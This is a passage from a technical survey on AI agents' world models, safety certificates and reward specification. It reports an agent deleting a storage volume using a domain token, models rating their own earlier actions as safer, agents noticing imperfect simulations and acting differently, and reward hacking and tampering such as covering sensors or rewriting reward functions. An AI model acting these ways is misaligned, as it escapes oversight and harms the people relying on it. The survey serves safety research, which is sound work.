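Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert during the later training. A small transformer learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from the records of players who knew the code. The correct settings for ten switches were the same in every game, while the other five changed. Because the recorded players always succeeded, the model learned to predict that its own guesses would open the lock too. Further training on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, cut the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler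 divergence, from 1.39 to 0.18. The model largely stopped predicting that its guesses were right, although its success rate rose only from 16% to 17%.

### An action as proof of its own safety

Engineers often check that nobody needs a storage volume before they delete it, and the command log may not record the check. Suppose 20% of volumes are disposable, and engineers delete 90% of those and 1% of the rest. If an engineer deleted a volume, the probability that it was disposable is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.008) ≈ 0.96. If an agent deletes a volume without checking, the probability is still 0.20. An agent that uses 0.96 for its own deletions is wrongly treating the fact that it deleted a volume as evidence that the volume was disposable.

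The error does most harm after the agent has acted, when it should be checking the backups or alerting somebody. It can also occur before the agent acts, if the agent compares its options by predicting what usually follows each one in the logs. The PocketOS record does not establish that the error caused the deletion.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a related bias in current models. They asked ten models to judge the risk or correctness of actions. The models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting this made approval of insecure code five times more likely. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

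This only partly matches the theory. A model that mistakes its actions for an informed expert's should be misled by any action placed in its own earlier turn, but the bias was usually much weaker when another model had produced the action. Some form of commitment to an earlier choice may explain the bias better. Whatever the cause, moving the action to a new conversation before asking for a judgement is an easy precaution.

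A model can also treat its own past mistakes as evidence about what comes next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, then rewrote the history to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They hypothesise that a system trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled record with more errors. In the terms used above, θ would be the competence of whoever wrote the record.

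Larger models were no less prone to this, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were not affected. That is consistent with the padlock result, since developers train such models heavily on their own attempts, but the extra reasoning may explain it instead. *DeLoop* (2026) reports a similar benefit for agents that repeat an action and get the same result. Training one model on examples of its own loops cut the rate of looping from 38.5% to 12.9%. The loops look like the slot-machine player stuck on one arm, but the experiment did not test whether they have the same cause.

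### Can a model learn about interventions from text?

A system trained only to predict text may be able to get past association, although Pearl's rule seems to imply otherwise. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether ChatGPT had changed his view. Pearl replied that the restriction no longer holds when the data is text, because text may contain information from the higher levels. For example, someone who reads that aspirin relieved headaches in a trial learns the result of an intervention without performing one. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes the same point about scientific writing, which often describes what happens when somebody holds one part of a system fixed.

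Pearl still doubted that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a January 2026 episode of the Making Sense podcast, he argued that more data and computing power will not produce the causal reasoning that general intelligence needs, according to the episode's published summary.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested the optimistic case in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They generated text in an artificial language from 59,049 causal systems, each with four variables, and trained a transformer to predict the next symbol. For most systems, the text included both the results of interventions and worked answers to counterfactual questions, but for 1,000 it included only the results of interventions.

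The transformer answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.016, against 2.2 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. It could not have memorised the answers. In one reported example, editing the network's internal record of a causal link changed its answers to match the edited system. So training a network on prediction can produce a usable causal model. However, the training text marked every intervention with a special symbol, which ordinary logs of expert behaviour lack.

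*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) found that a network may fail to use interventional evidence even when it has plenty. The test used artificial worlds in which raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes high X go with low Y in the observational records. Increasing the share of interventional examples in training from none to all did not make small transformers better at identifying the direction of the effect.

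The records in the prompt mattered much more. With only observational records, the network reversed the effect in 29 of 50 worlds. With a mixture of observational and interventional records, it reversed the effect in 19. A network trained on prompts containing only the results of interventions on X got 41 worlds right when given such prompts. It reversed the effect in four, about as many as sampling noise would produce. Deleting the observational records from a mixed prompt restored much of the correct response without retraining. The network had learned to use interventions, but the observational records made it less able to do so. An agent's prompt often contains the same mixture, with logs of what other people did alongside the results of the agent's own commands.

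Researchers also disagree about whether causal structure can be read out of a trained predictor. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, argue that next-symbol training implicitly teaches a model which variables are independent of which others, and they use this to look for causes in a single stream of events. But independences are facts about association, and different causal diagrams can imply the same ones. Kaddour and colleagues point out that this happens in the sprinkler example when some of the arrows are reversed. The order of events can help determine an arrow's direction, but it does not rule out a hidden common cause. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) reports promising early signs that a forecaster's weights revealed causal links and that interventional data made them clearer,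 but both findings proved less robust on closer testing.

### What training by trial and error adds

A reinforcement learning system intervenes directly, because it acts and observes what follows. Its actions cannot reflect an expert's hidden knowledge, so the false correlation in the padlock records does not arise. Pearl nevertheless told Mackenzie that such systems are only at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move gives a better chance of checkmate than another, but in Pearl's view, without a causal model it cannot infer anything about a move it has not tried or about two interventions combined.

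This is too strong if taken literally, because chess programs trained by self-play find good moves in positions they have never encountered. A system trained by trial and error may also acquire the kind of model Pearl has in mind. Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that an agent with low average regret on a suitable range of tasks must encode an approximate model of what its actions do, though not of counterfactuals.

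The guarantee covers only what the tasks test. An agent can't safely practise actions such as deleting live customer databases, so for these it has to rely on what it learned from text, simulated systems and less dangerous commands.

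## Models of an environment that responds to actions

An agent that cannot safely practise an action can practise it on a model of its environment instead. Unlike a model that forecasts text or the weather, this model needs a separate forecast for each action the agent might take. Computational mechanics, the theory behind epsilon-machines, has an extension that covers this case.

### Interfaces

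The complete set of these forecasts is an interface. For every sequence of actions, it gives the probability of every sequence of observations:

P(*o*₁*o*₂…*o*ₜ | do(*a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₜ)), for every length *t*.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, developed the theory for communication channels with memory. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, applied it to AI agents and the worlds they act in. Both papers mostly assume that later actions cannot change the probabilities of earlier observations.

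For the robot in the four-cell corridor, the probability of two blanks in a row is 0.37 if it tries to go east twice and 0.63 if it tries to go west twice. Both probabilities come from the same interface, which does not depend on the robot's policy because it is the product of the environment's factors μ alone.

A table of an environment's response probabilities lists action sequences fixed in advance, but it also determines what happens to an agent that reacts to what it sees. Dividing the entry for the first two steps by the entry for the first step gives the conditional probability of the environment's second response. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by the action probabilities of any policy gives the probability of any history under that policy.

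### Transducers

An interface is an infinite list, so nobody can write it down entry by entry. A transducer is a machine with hidden memory that generates the list. For each action *a* and observation *o* it has a table T(*o* | *a*), which gives the probability that the machine, in a given hidden state, outputs *o* and moves to each other state. If *b* is the belief state before the first action, then

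P(*o*₁…*o*ₜ | do(*a*₁…*a*ₜ)) = *b* T(*o*₁ | *a*₁) … T(*o*ₜ | *a*ₜ) **1**,

where multiplying by **1** adds up the probabilities of all the final states.

If actions make no difference, the tables are the same for every action and *a* drops out of the formula. The model is then a hidden Markov model, the kind of machine that produced Zero-One-Random. Barnett and Crutchfield give the example of the All-is-Golden channel, which outputs random bits, never with two zeros in a row, whatever its input. An agent connected to this channel can predict its output but not influence it.

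Rosas and colleagues prove that every interface of this kind has at least one transducer. Their proof uses the whole history as the hidden state, which works but is very wasteful. Most of the theory is about how much of that history a model can discard.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose a machine has one button, and at each step an agent can wait or press. A working machine produces a part with probability 0.9 at each step and nothing otherwise. In the harmless world, pressing the button has no effect. In the fragile world, a press breaks the machine, and it produces nothing from that step on.

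The harmless world needs one hidden state, while the fragile world needs two, "working" and "broken", and cannot return from "broken" to "working".

Now suppose the records contain only "wait". A record of *n* steps with *k* parts has probability 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ in both worlds. For ten steps with nine parts in a given order, that is 0.039. Someone who starts out thinking the worlds equally likely will therefore still think so after a million steps, even though a predictor could forecast the records as well as anyone can.

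If nothing comes out after a single press, the probability of the fragile world rises from 0.5 to (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.91, and a second step without a part raises it to 0.99. But if the world is fragile, the press that gave the agent this information also broke the machine.

Barnett and Crutchfield make the general point that knowing what a channel does to one input process does not determine the channel. They mention a pair of input and output processes that infinitely many channels would fit. More data of the same kind does not help, so the agent needs records of other actions or another source, such as a manual with a warning against pressing the button.

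### The epsilon-transducer

An epsilon-machine groups histories that lead to the same forecasts. The epsilon-transducer does the same for an environment that responds to actions. Two histories are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future observations under *every* sequence of future actions. Each group of equivalent histories becomes one state.

Suppose an observer thinks the harmless and fragile worlds equally likely. The epsilon-transducer then has one state for histories without a press and another for histories in which a part has appeared since the first press, which proves the world harmless. In both states, the next "wait" and every "wait" after it produce a part with probability 0.9. But a press produces a part with probability 0.45 in the first state and 0.9 in the second. An epsilon-machine built from "wait" records would not separate these two states.

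The epsilon-transducer has further states for histories in which nothing has come out since the first press. The probability that a part comes out next is 0.08 after one empty step and 0.009 after two, and it falls again with each further empty step. The epsilon-transducer therefore has infinitely many states, although three are enough to simulate the situation: "harmless", "fragile and working" and "fragile and broken".

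Rosas and colleagues prove that the epsilon-transducer is the smallest model that predicts the interface using only information from the past. Merging the states that behave identically turns any other predictive model into the epsilon-transducer. They conclude that it marks the limit of what an agent can learn about its environment through a given interface.

How much of the epsilon-transducer's memory is used depends on the agent. Barnett and Crutchfield measure this by the entropy of the transducer's states. One of their channels outputs 1 only when the current and previous inputs are both 0. It stores zero bits if the input is all 1s, because it stays in one state, and one bit if the input is a series of fair coin tosses. The machine with the button also stays in one state if the agent only waits, so a complicated environment can look simple to an agent that does little.

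The sequences in their framework stretch infinitely far into the past, so if somebody presses the button every so often, the fragile machine broke long ago. This limitation matters for safety. Rosas and colleagues start their sequences at a first step, so their version can represent the moment the machine breaks.

### Small models and readable models

*AI in a vat* takes its name from a thought experiment in which a computer feeds signals to a brain in a vat, and the brain cannot tell that it has no body. Rosas and colleagues put an AI agent in the brain's place. A developer wants to test the agent in a simulated world before releasing it. Simulating the real world exactly would take too much computation, but the agent interacts with the world only through an interface, by taking actions and receiving observations. Any transducer that responds to actions as the real world would is therefore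 just as good for the test, because no agent, however capable, could tell the difference.

Many transducers have the same interface, so the developer can choose among them. The developer can save memory by merging hidden states that behave identically under every action, a technique called bisimulation. This preserves the interface but does not always produce the smallest model.

For example, suppose a device stores two bits. One action loads two random bits and displays them. Two other actions read the first or the second bit, and either one resets both bits to 0. The device has four hidden states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. No two of them behave identically, so none can be merged. But the forecasts for 11 equal those for 10 plus those for 01 minus those for 00. A model can therefore drop the state 11 and represent it by giving 10, 01 and 00 the weights 1, 1 and −1.

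The weights add up to 1 and every forecast is correct, but a "probability" of −1 has no ordinary meaning, so nobody can simulate a run of the hidden states or say which of them the device is in. Rosas and colleagues show that models with such negative weights can always reach the minimum size, and that practical algorithms exist for finding them. However, the internal states of these models can't be interpreted. A developer might accept this when checking only whether an agent passes a test, but would not when trying to find out why it failed.

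### Running a model backwards

Some transducers can run in reverse, from each hidden state to the one before it, which could help investigators trace a bad outcome to its origin. Rosas and colleagues prove that a transducer can be reversed if and only if, given the later state and the action taken at that step, the earlier state does not depend on any other action. Hidden Markov models have no actions and always meet this condition, so only the actions can prevent reversal.

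The fragile machine does not meet this condition. If it is broken after a "wait", it was already broken before. But if it is broken after a press, either that press or an earlier one may have broken it, and only the rest of the action record can show which. A model that steps backwards one action at a time could not determine whether the machine was working before the press.

Investigators who have the whole record can still calculate the probability of each earlier state. Suppose that each press breaks a working machine only half the time. Somebody presses at steps 1 and 2, gets no part either time, and then finds the machine broken. The probability that the first press breaks the machine and this record follows is 0.5. For the second press, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025, because the machine must survive the first press, fail by chance to produce a part, and then break. Given the record,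 the probability that the first press broke the machine is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.525, or about 0.95.

Rosas and colleagues suggest using such calculations to find tipping points and "danger zones", states that often lead to trouble later. In a large model, this could be more useful than a forecast because developers can start tests in the danger zones they find.

### Splitting a model into parts

A single transducer for a realistic environment would be enormous. For example, an environment made of eight parts with four hidden states each has 4⁸ = 65,536 joint states, while eight separate models have 32 states in total. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) shows how to split a large transducer into smaller ones that feed into each other.

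Boyd and colleagues' method searches the recorded variables for the smallest group that could be the output of a transducer whose inputs are all the other variables. It splits that group off as a module and repeats the search on the rest until nothing more can be split off. They compare this to factoring a whole number into primes.

The test for whether a transducer could have produced a set of records depends on what the records contain. If they include the hidden memory, the test checks that the past gives no information about later outputs beyond what the present memory and the inputs give. If they contain only inputs and outputs, the test checks whether earlier outputs give information about later inputs beyond what the earlier inputs give. If they do, no transducer could produce those outputs, because they would have to depend on inputs that had not yet arrived.

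This second test fails when the agent reacts to its environment. If the agent presses the button whenever the machine produces nothing, earlier outputs predict later inputs, so the machine's outputs appear to depend on future inputs. Boyd and colleagues restrict the method to networks without feedback and leave feedback for later work. Until then, anyone who applies the method to agents needs records in which the actions were fixed in advance or chosen at random. The split may also not be unique.

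A split into separate parts can also hide a connection that no recorded action had used. In PocketOS's records, managing web domains and deleting storage might well have looked separate until the agent used a domain token to delete a volume.

### Simulated tests and safety certificates

With an accurate transducer, a developer could test the same agent from thousands of starting points, including dangerous ones, without harming anybody. This method requires no assumptions about how the agent works inside, so it would apply to both a language model and a chess program.

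In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others proposed giving an AI system a safety certificate based on three components. A world model describes what the system's actions do, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification in the model. A proof can cover every situation in the model, whereas tests sample only some of them. Rosas and colleagues cite this proposal as a motivation.

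However, the proof applies only to the model. Suppose the specification is that the machine with the button still works after 100 steps, and the agent presses the button with probability 0.01 at each step. If the button is harmless in the model, the modelled machine is certain to still work, and a verifier can prove it. If pressing the button breaks the real machine, the probability that it still works is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, even though the proof is correct and the model fits every "wait" record perfectly.

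A certificate can allow for small errors in the model. If the model's forecast for the next observation is never off by more than ε in any situation the agent can reach, the probability of an outcome over T steps is off by at most εT. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.1. But the forecast must be this accurate for every action the agent might take. The harmless model's forecasts are exact when the agent waits but off by 0.9 when it presses, so the model's average accuracy on past records doesn't show whether the certificate is sound.

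One response is to require a proof in every model that fits the records. Only an agent that never presses the button would pass, because any other agent would fail in the fragile world. This protects the machine but rules out pressing a button that may be harmless, and it works only if somebody included the fragile world among the models.

Such errors are easy to make in real systems. A simulator built from the behaviour of Railway's website would have modelled deletion as reversible, but the PocketOS agent used the API, which had no undo.

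Rosas and colleagues assume that the model reproduces the interface perfectly and leave approximate models to future work. This is the largest gap between the theory and its intended use. Their claim that no agent could detect the simulation also depends on this assumption, since a capable agent may notice an imperfect copy and behave differently in it.

### The good regulator theorem

Developers might not have to build a world model by hand if every capable agent already contained one that they could extract. The oldest argument that every capable agent must contain a world model is a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room.

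Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than the title of their paper suggests. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system, but it can assign the same action to every state.

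For example, an agent that always waits never breaks the machine in either world. It is therefore a perfect regulator of the machine's condition, even though nothing in it depends on whether pressing is dangerous.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". They prove a replacement that covers every good regulator but uses a different notion of a model. Their theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

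Their definition uses pairs, each consisting of a state of the agent and a state of the environment. A pair is good if the goal is met in it. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good pairs that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then interpret an agent in internal state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with *x* in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs always change consistently with what the agent observes, and that the agent's actions make sense given those beliefs.

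Every good regulator can be *interpreted* as having a model, but the interpretation may be trivial. For example, a doorstop holds a door open and has only one internal state. An observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere it should be. A detective's beliefs, at the other extreme, change with each clue. The agent that always waits is like the doorstop. An observer may attribute to it the belief that the machine is working, but cannot learn anything about the button by examining the agent.

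Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that a model belongs partly to the observer. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) give a further reason for caution in *Formalising the intentional stance*, where they prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment. We therefore can't separate an agent's beliefs from its goals using its behaviour alone. The agent that always waits might be avoiding a dangerous button, or it might have the goal of waiting.

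### What many goals reveal

Richens and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by choosing the goals themselves. An observer who knows an agent's goal and sees what it does only has to work out what the agent's policy implies about the world. An observer can learn little from one goal, so they consider an agent that can pursue many different goals on request. A goal may have several stages, and the number of stages is its depth *n*.

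Suppose that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines every transition probability P in the environment, to within

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability ½ and an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1 at depth 101 and 0.01 at depth 10,001. So even an agent that fails often must encode an accurate model in its policy if it can handle very long tasks.

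Another proof shows that an agent with no foresight can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A world model becomes necessary only when goals take several steps, so simple regulators are poor evidence about capable agents.

The error bound is less reassuring for rare events. If a transition has probability 0.001 and the agent has δ = 0.1 at depth 101, the bound allows an error of about 0.005, five times the probability. The agent may therefore act as if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents need not learn low-probability transitions, which can include the accidents that matter most for safety.

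In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem. This suggests that the assumption is stronger than necessary.

### Betting goals

Nayebi's theorem requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, which are bets about what an action does. It also covers agents that sometimes act at random.

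In this example, the corridor robot can now see which cell it is in. An attempt to go east from cell 2 reaches cell 3 with true probability 0.9. The robot uses its first move to predict how many of its next *n* attempts will succeed. Going west means at most *k*, and going east means more than *k*. The robot then has to keep returning to cell 2 until it has made all *n* attempts, and it achieves the goal if its prediction is correct.

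When *n* = 10, a robot that bets optimally chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* from 0 to 8, because even nine or more successes have probability 0.74. It switches at *k* = 9, because ten successes have probability only 0.35. An observer who sees the nine bets on "more than *k*", without seeing any attempts, estimates the transition probability as (9 − ½) ÷ 10 = 0.85. With *n* = 100, the robot switches at *k* = 90, and the estimate is 0.895.

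Real agents bet imperfectly. Let *d* be the average regret, measured as a share of the best achievable chance of success. Nayebi's bound on the average error of the estimates is

*t*/√*n* + *d*/*c* + O(1/*n*),

where the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The constants depend on a margin *m* between 0 and ½, which separates clear bets from close calls:

*t* = √((1 + 2*m*) ÷ (1 − 2*m*)) and *c* = 4*m* ÷ (1 + 2*m*).

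With *m* = 0.25, a bet is clear if the better side wins at least 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, choosing the worse side lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25, a loss of two thirds, so *c* = 0.67. If the average regret is 0.05, the agent can be wrong on clear bets with an average probability of at most 0.05 ÷ 0.67 = 0.075, which is the second term.

The first term covers close calls, which provide little information because the two sides of the bet are about equally good. They occur only when *k* is near the expected number of successes. For the robot with *n* = 100, the number of successes has a standard deviation of 3, and a bet is a close call when *k* is within *t* = 1.73 standard deviations of 90, or about five successes on either side. As *n* grows, the share of bets that are close calls shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

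For *m* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.05, the two leading terms are:

- at *n* = 100, 0.173 + 0.075, or about 0.25
- at *n* = 10,000, 0.017 + 0.075, or about 0.09

Longer goals help only up to a point, because the regret term does not depend on *n*. A larger margin lowers the regret term, but never below *d*. With *m* = 0.45 the term falls to 0.053, but *t* rises to 4.36, so the goals must be much longer before the total improves.

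These figures are weaker than they look because they average over every combination of state, action and next state, and most such transitions rarely or never happen. In a world with N states the average transition probability is 1/N, so a model that assigns every transition zero probability has an average error of only 1/N. That error is 0.25 for the four-cell corridor, no worse than the bound at *n* = 100. In a world with 20 states it is 0.05, which is below the bound of 0.09 at *n* = 10,000. The guarantee is informative in a large world only if the agent's average regret is well below 1/N.

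### What stays out of reach

Some facts cannot be inferred even from an agent's perfect bets. Counterfactuals, which Nayebi's theorem excludes, are one example. Suppose the robot slips when it tries to go east. If the floor was wet, it would have slipped going west too, but if the east motor failed, it would not. Both explanations can give the same probabilities for each action taken separately, so the bets cannot distinguish them. The bets also do not generally show which of two simultaneous features of a state causes the other.

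Both theorems assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the number of states is finite and that the transition probabilities never change. When the agent sees only part of the state, ordinary bets reveal even less. An agent that bets on an event at even odds makes the same choice whether the event has probability 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi shows that the probability itself can be recovered if the agent also has to choose between the event and lotteries with known odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries and a regret of *d*, the average squared error is at most 2*d* + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15.

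Partial observation also makes memory necessary. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that may be in one of several environments and is not told which. Suppose two of them look the same at some point but require different actions there, and the wrong action gives a loss of 0.4. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must choose the same way in both, so it loses at least 0.2 on average in at least one of them. If an agent always reaches that point and loses less than 0.2 on average in each environment, its memory must distinguish them.

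The result does not apply if one action is good enough in both environments. For example, an agent that can do well by waiting in both the harmless environment and the fragile one does not need to learn or remember which one it is in.

Richens and colleagues hope that developers can extract world models from capable agents and use them in safety checks. They note that these models should improve as agents become more capable. They prove that the policy encodes the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

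The theorems do not cover irreversible actions. Both Richens and colleagues and Nayebi assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state, as the robot can when it returns to cell 2 for another attempt. The fragile machine violates this assumption because, if the first press of the button breaks it, the agent cannot return to a working machine and try again. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that a capable agent's policy contains an accurate model of what that press would do.

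## Specifying what the agent should do

A world model lets an agent predict the effects of its actions, but the agent also needs a specification of what people want it to do, such as a reward or an instruction. Most of the theory is about rewards, although people mostly direct today's agents with instructions in ordinary language.

Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot for every patch of floor that a sensor reports as clean. Three different things can go wrong:

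- Misspecified reward: the stated reward differs from the intended one. The sensor can't see the corners, so the robot leaves them dirty.
- Reward tampering: the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. The robot covers the sensor with a picture of a clean floor.
- Goal misgeneralisation: the agent learns a goal other than the stated one. In every training room the dirt was on carpet, so the robot learned to vacuum carpets. In a new building it vacuums clean carpets and ignores muddy tiles.

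A robot that neglects the corners or covers the sensor keeps earning high rewards, so the problem can't be detected from the reward record. The carpet robot's failure is easy to notice because its rewards fall as soon as it moves to the new building.

Researchers use "reward hacking" for exploiting a misspecified reward and often for tampering with the reward signal as well. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats tampering as a kind of reward hacking but points out that a misspecified reward needs a better specification, while tampering calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

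### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, which the agent optimises. Write J₁(π) for the value of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

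J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π′ to π looks like an improvement by the proxy but makes things worse. Suppose the cleaning robot has three policies:

| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 8 | 8 |
| Cover the sensor | 10 | 0 |
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 |

The proxy reward ranks covering the sensor above cleaning, but the true reward ranks cleaning higher, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A robot that maximises the proxy covers the sensor, with a regret of 8 under the true reward. The rankings of covering and idling do not make the pair hackable, because the definition allows one reward to rank two policies equally while the other ranks one higher.

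The designers might deduct 3 points for covering the sensor, which lowers that policy's proxy value to 7. The proxy then ranks no two of the three policies in the wrong order, so the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

The fix fails if the robot can also choose between policies at random. A robot that always covers the sensor has a proxy value of 7 and a true value of 0. One that cleans on half of its runs and idles on the rest has a value of 4 by both measures, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order. The same problem arises with any positive score for covering, since a robot that cleans rarely enough will have a lower proxy value but a higher true value.

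A negative score for covering the sensor also makes the proxy misrank some policies. If covering scores −3, a robot that cleans on one run in a hundred and covers the sensor on the others has a proxy value of about −2.9. The proxy ranks this robot below an idle one, although this robot does slightly more good. Only a score of exactly 0 avoids every reversal, and the proxy then ranks all policies as the true reward does.

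Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where every small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the region. On such a set of policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

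The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(*s*, *a*) · F(*s*, *a*),

where F(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. Value is therefore linear in these visit counts. If two linear functions never disagree about which way is up anywhere in an open region, they must increase in the same direction.

Ruling out bad policies does not help. The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies with close to the best proxy value, or only nearly deterministic policies.

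Skalse and colleagues prove a more positive result for finite sets of policies, where every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

Finding such a proxy still takes care. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that omits just the kitchen is unhackable, but one that counts just the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

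An agent with an accurate reward can still choose badly if its world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to two models of an environment, calling them exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose the designers of the machine with one button add a small bonus for pressing it. Pressing then ranks above waiting in a model where the button is harmless, and below it in a model where the button breaks the machine. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that even a finite set does not guarantee a way to avoid them.

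### How much the theorem should worry designers

The definition is very strict because it counts any reversal, including those that no learning process would ever act on. With the 3-point deduction in place, a robot that maximises the proxy will clean on every run. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also note that a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value is usually harmless because training is unlikely to find it, just as a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change.

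Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition of a hackable proxy in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy.

For example, suppose a reference policy cleans on 90% of runs and idles on the rest, so its true value is 7.2. Maximising the original proxy leads to covering the sensor, which has a true value of 0, so that proxy is hackable. With the deduction, maximising the proxy leads to cleaning every time, which has a true value of 8, so the proxy is not hackable. This definition is closer to what a designer wants to know, but applying it requires knowing which policy maximises the proxy. Skalse and colleagues avoided that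 assumption because training often stops at a suboptimal policy.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of its environment an agent could gain from controlling. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Some variables are the agent's decisions, some are utilities (the quantities it maximises), and the others describe the environment. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and every other arrow shows a causal influence.

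The cleaning robot's diagram has two paths from its action to its reward:

- action → floor → sensor reading → reward
- action → sensor's condition → sensor reading → reward

The designers want the robot to earn its reward through the floor. The other path creates the possibility of tampering.

The formal concept is an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the agent's total utility, and let X*d* be the value that a variable X would have taken under another decision *d*. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

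E[U with X set to X*d*] ≠ E[U].

The optimal policy for the original proxy is to cover the sensor, which earns a reward of 10. Suppose the robot took the same actions but the sensor stayed uncovered, as it would have if the robot had been idle. The reading would show a dirty floor, and the reward would be 0. Because the two rewards differ, the robot has an incentive to control the sensor's condition.

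Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, a diagram permits such an incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. Designers can therefore rule out an incentive by removing an arrow. They could seal the sensor so that the robot's actions cannot affect it, or base the reward on something else.

The paper gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks, so the system may earn more reward by making the user's opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. The remedy is to base the reward on predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward.

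A path shows that an incentive is possible, not that it exists or how strong it is. Some such incentives are harmless. For example, with the 3-point deduction, the robot earns 8 by cleaning and would earn 7 with a covered sensor, so it has an incentive to keep the sensor uncovered. The method depends on a correct diagram, since a missing arrow can hide an incentive.

### Tampering with the reward function and its input

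*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, which is usually a computer program, or corrupt the information the function receives. The second kind is called input tampering, and covering the sensor is an example.

In one example of reward function tampering, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent change the function directly. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then pushes both into the goal area.

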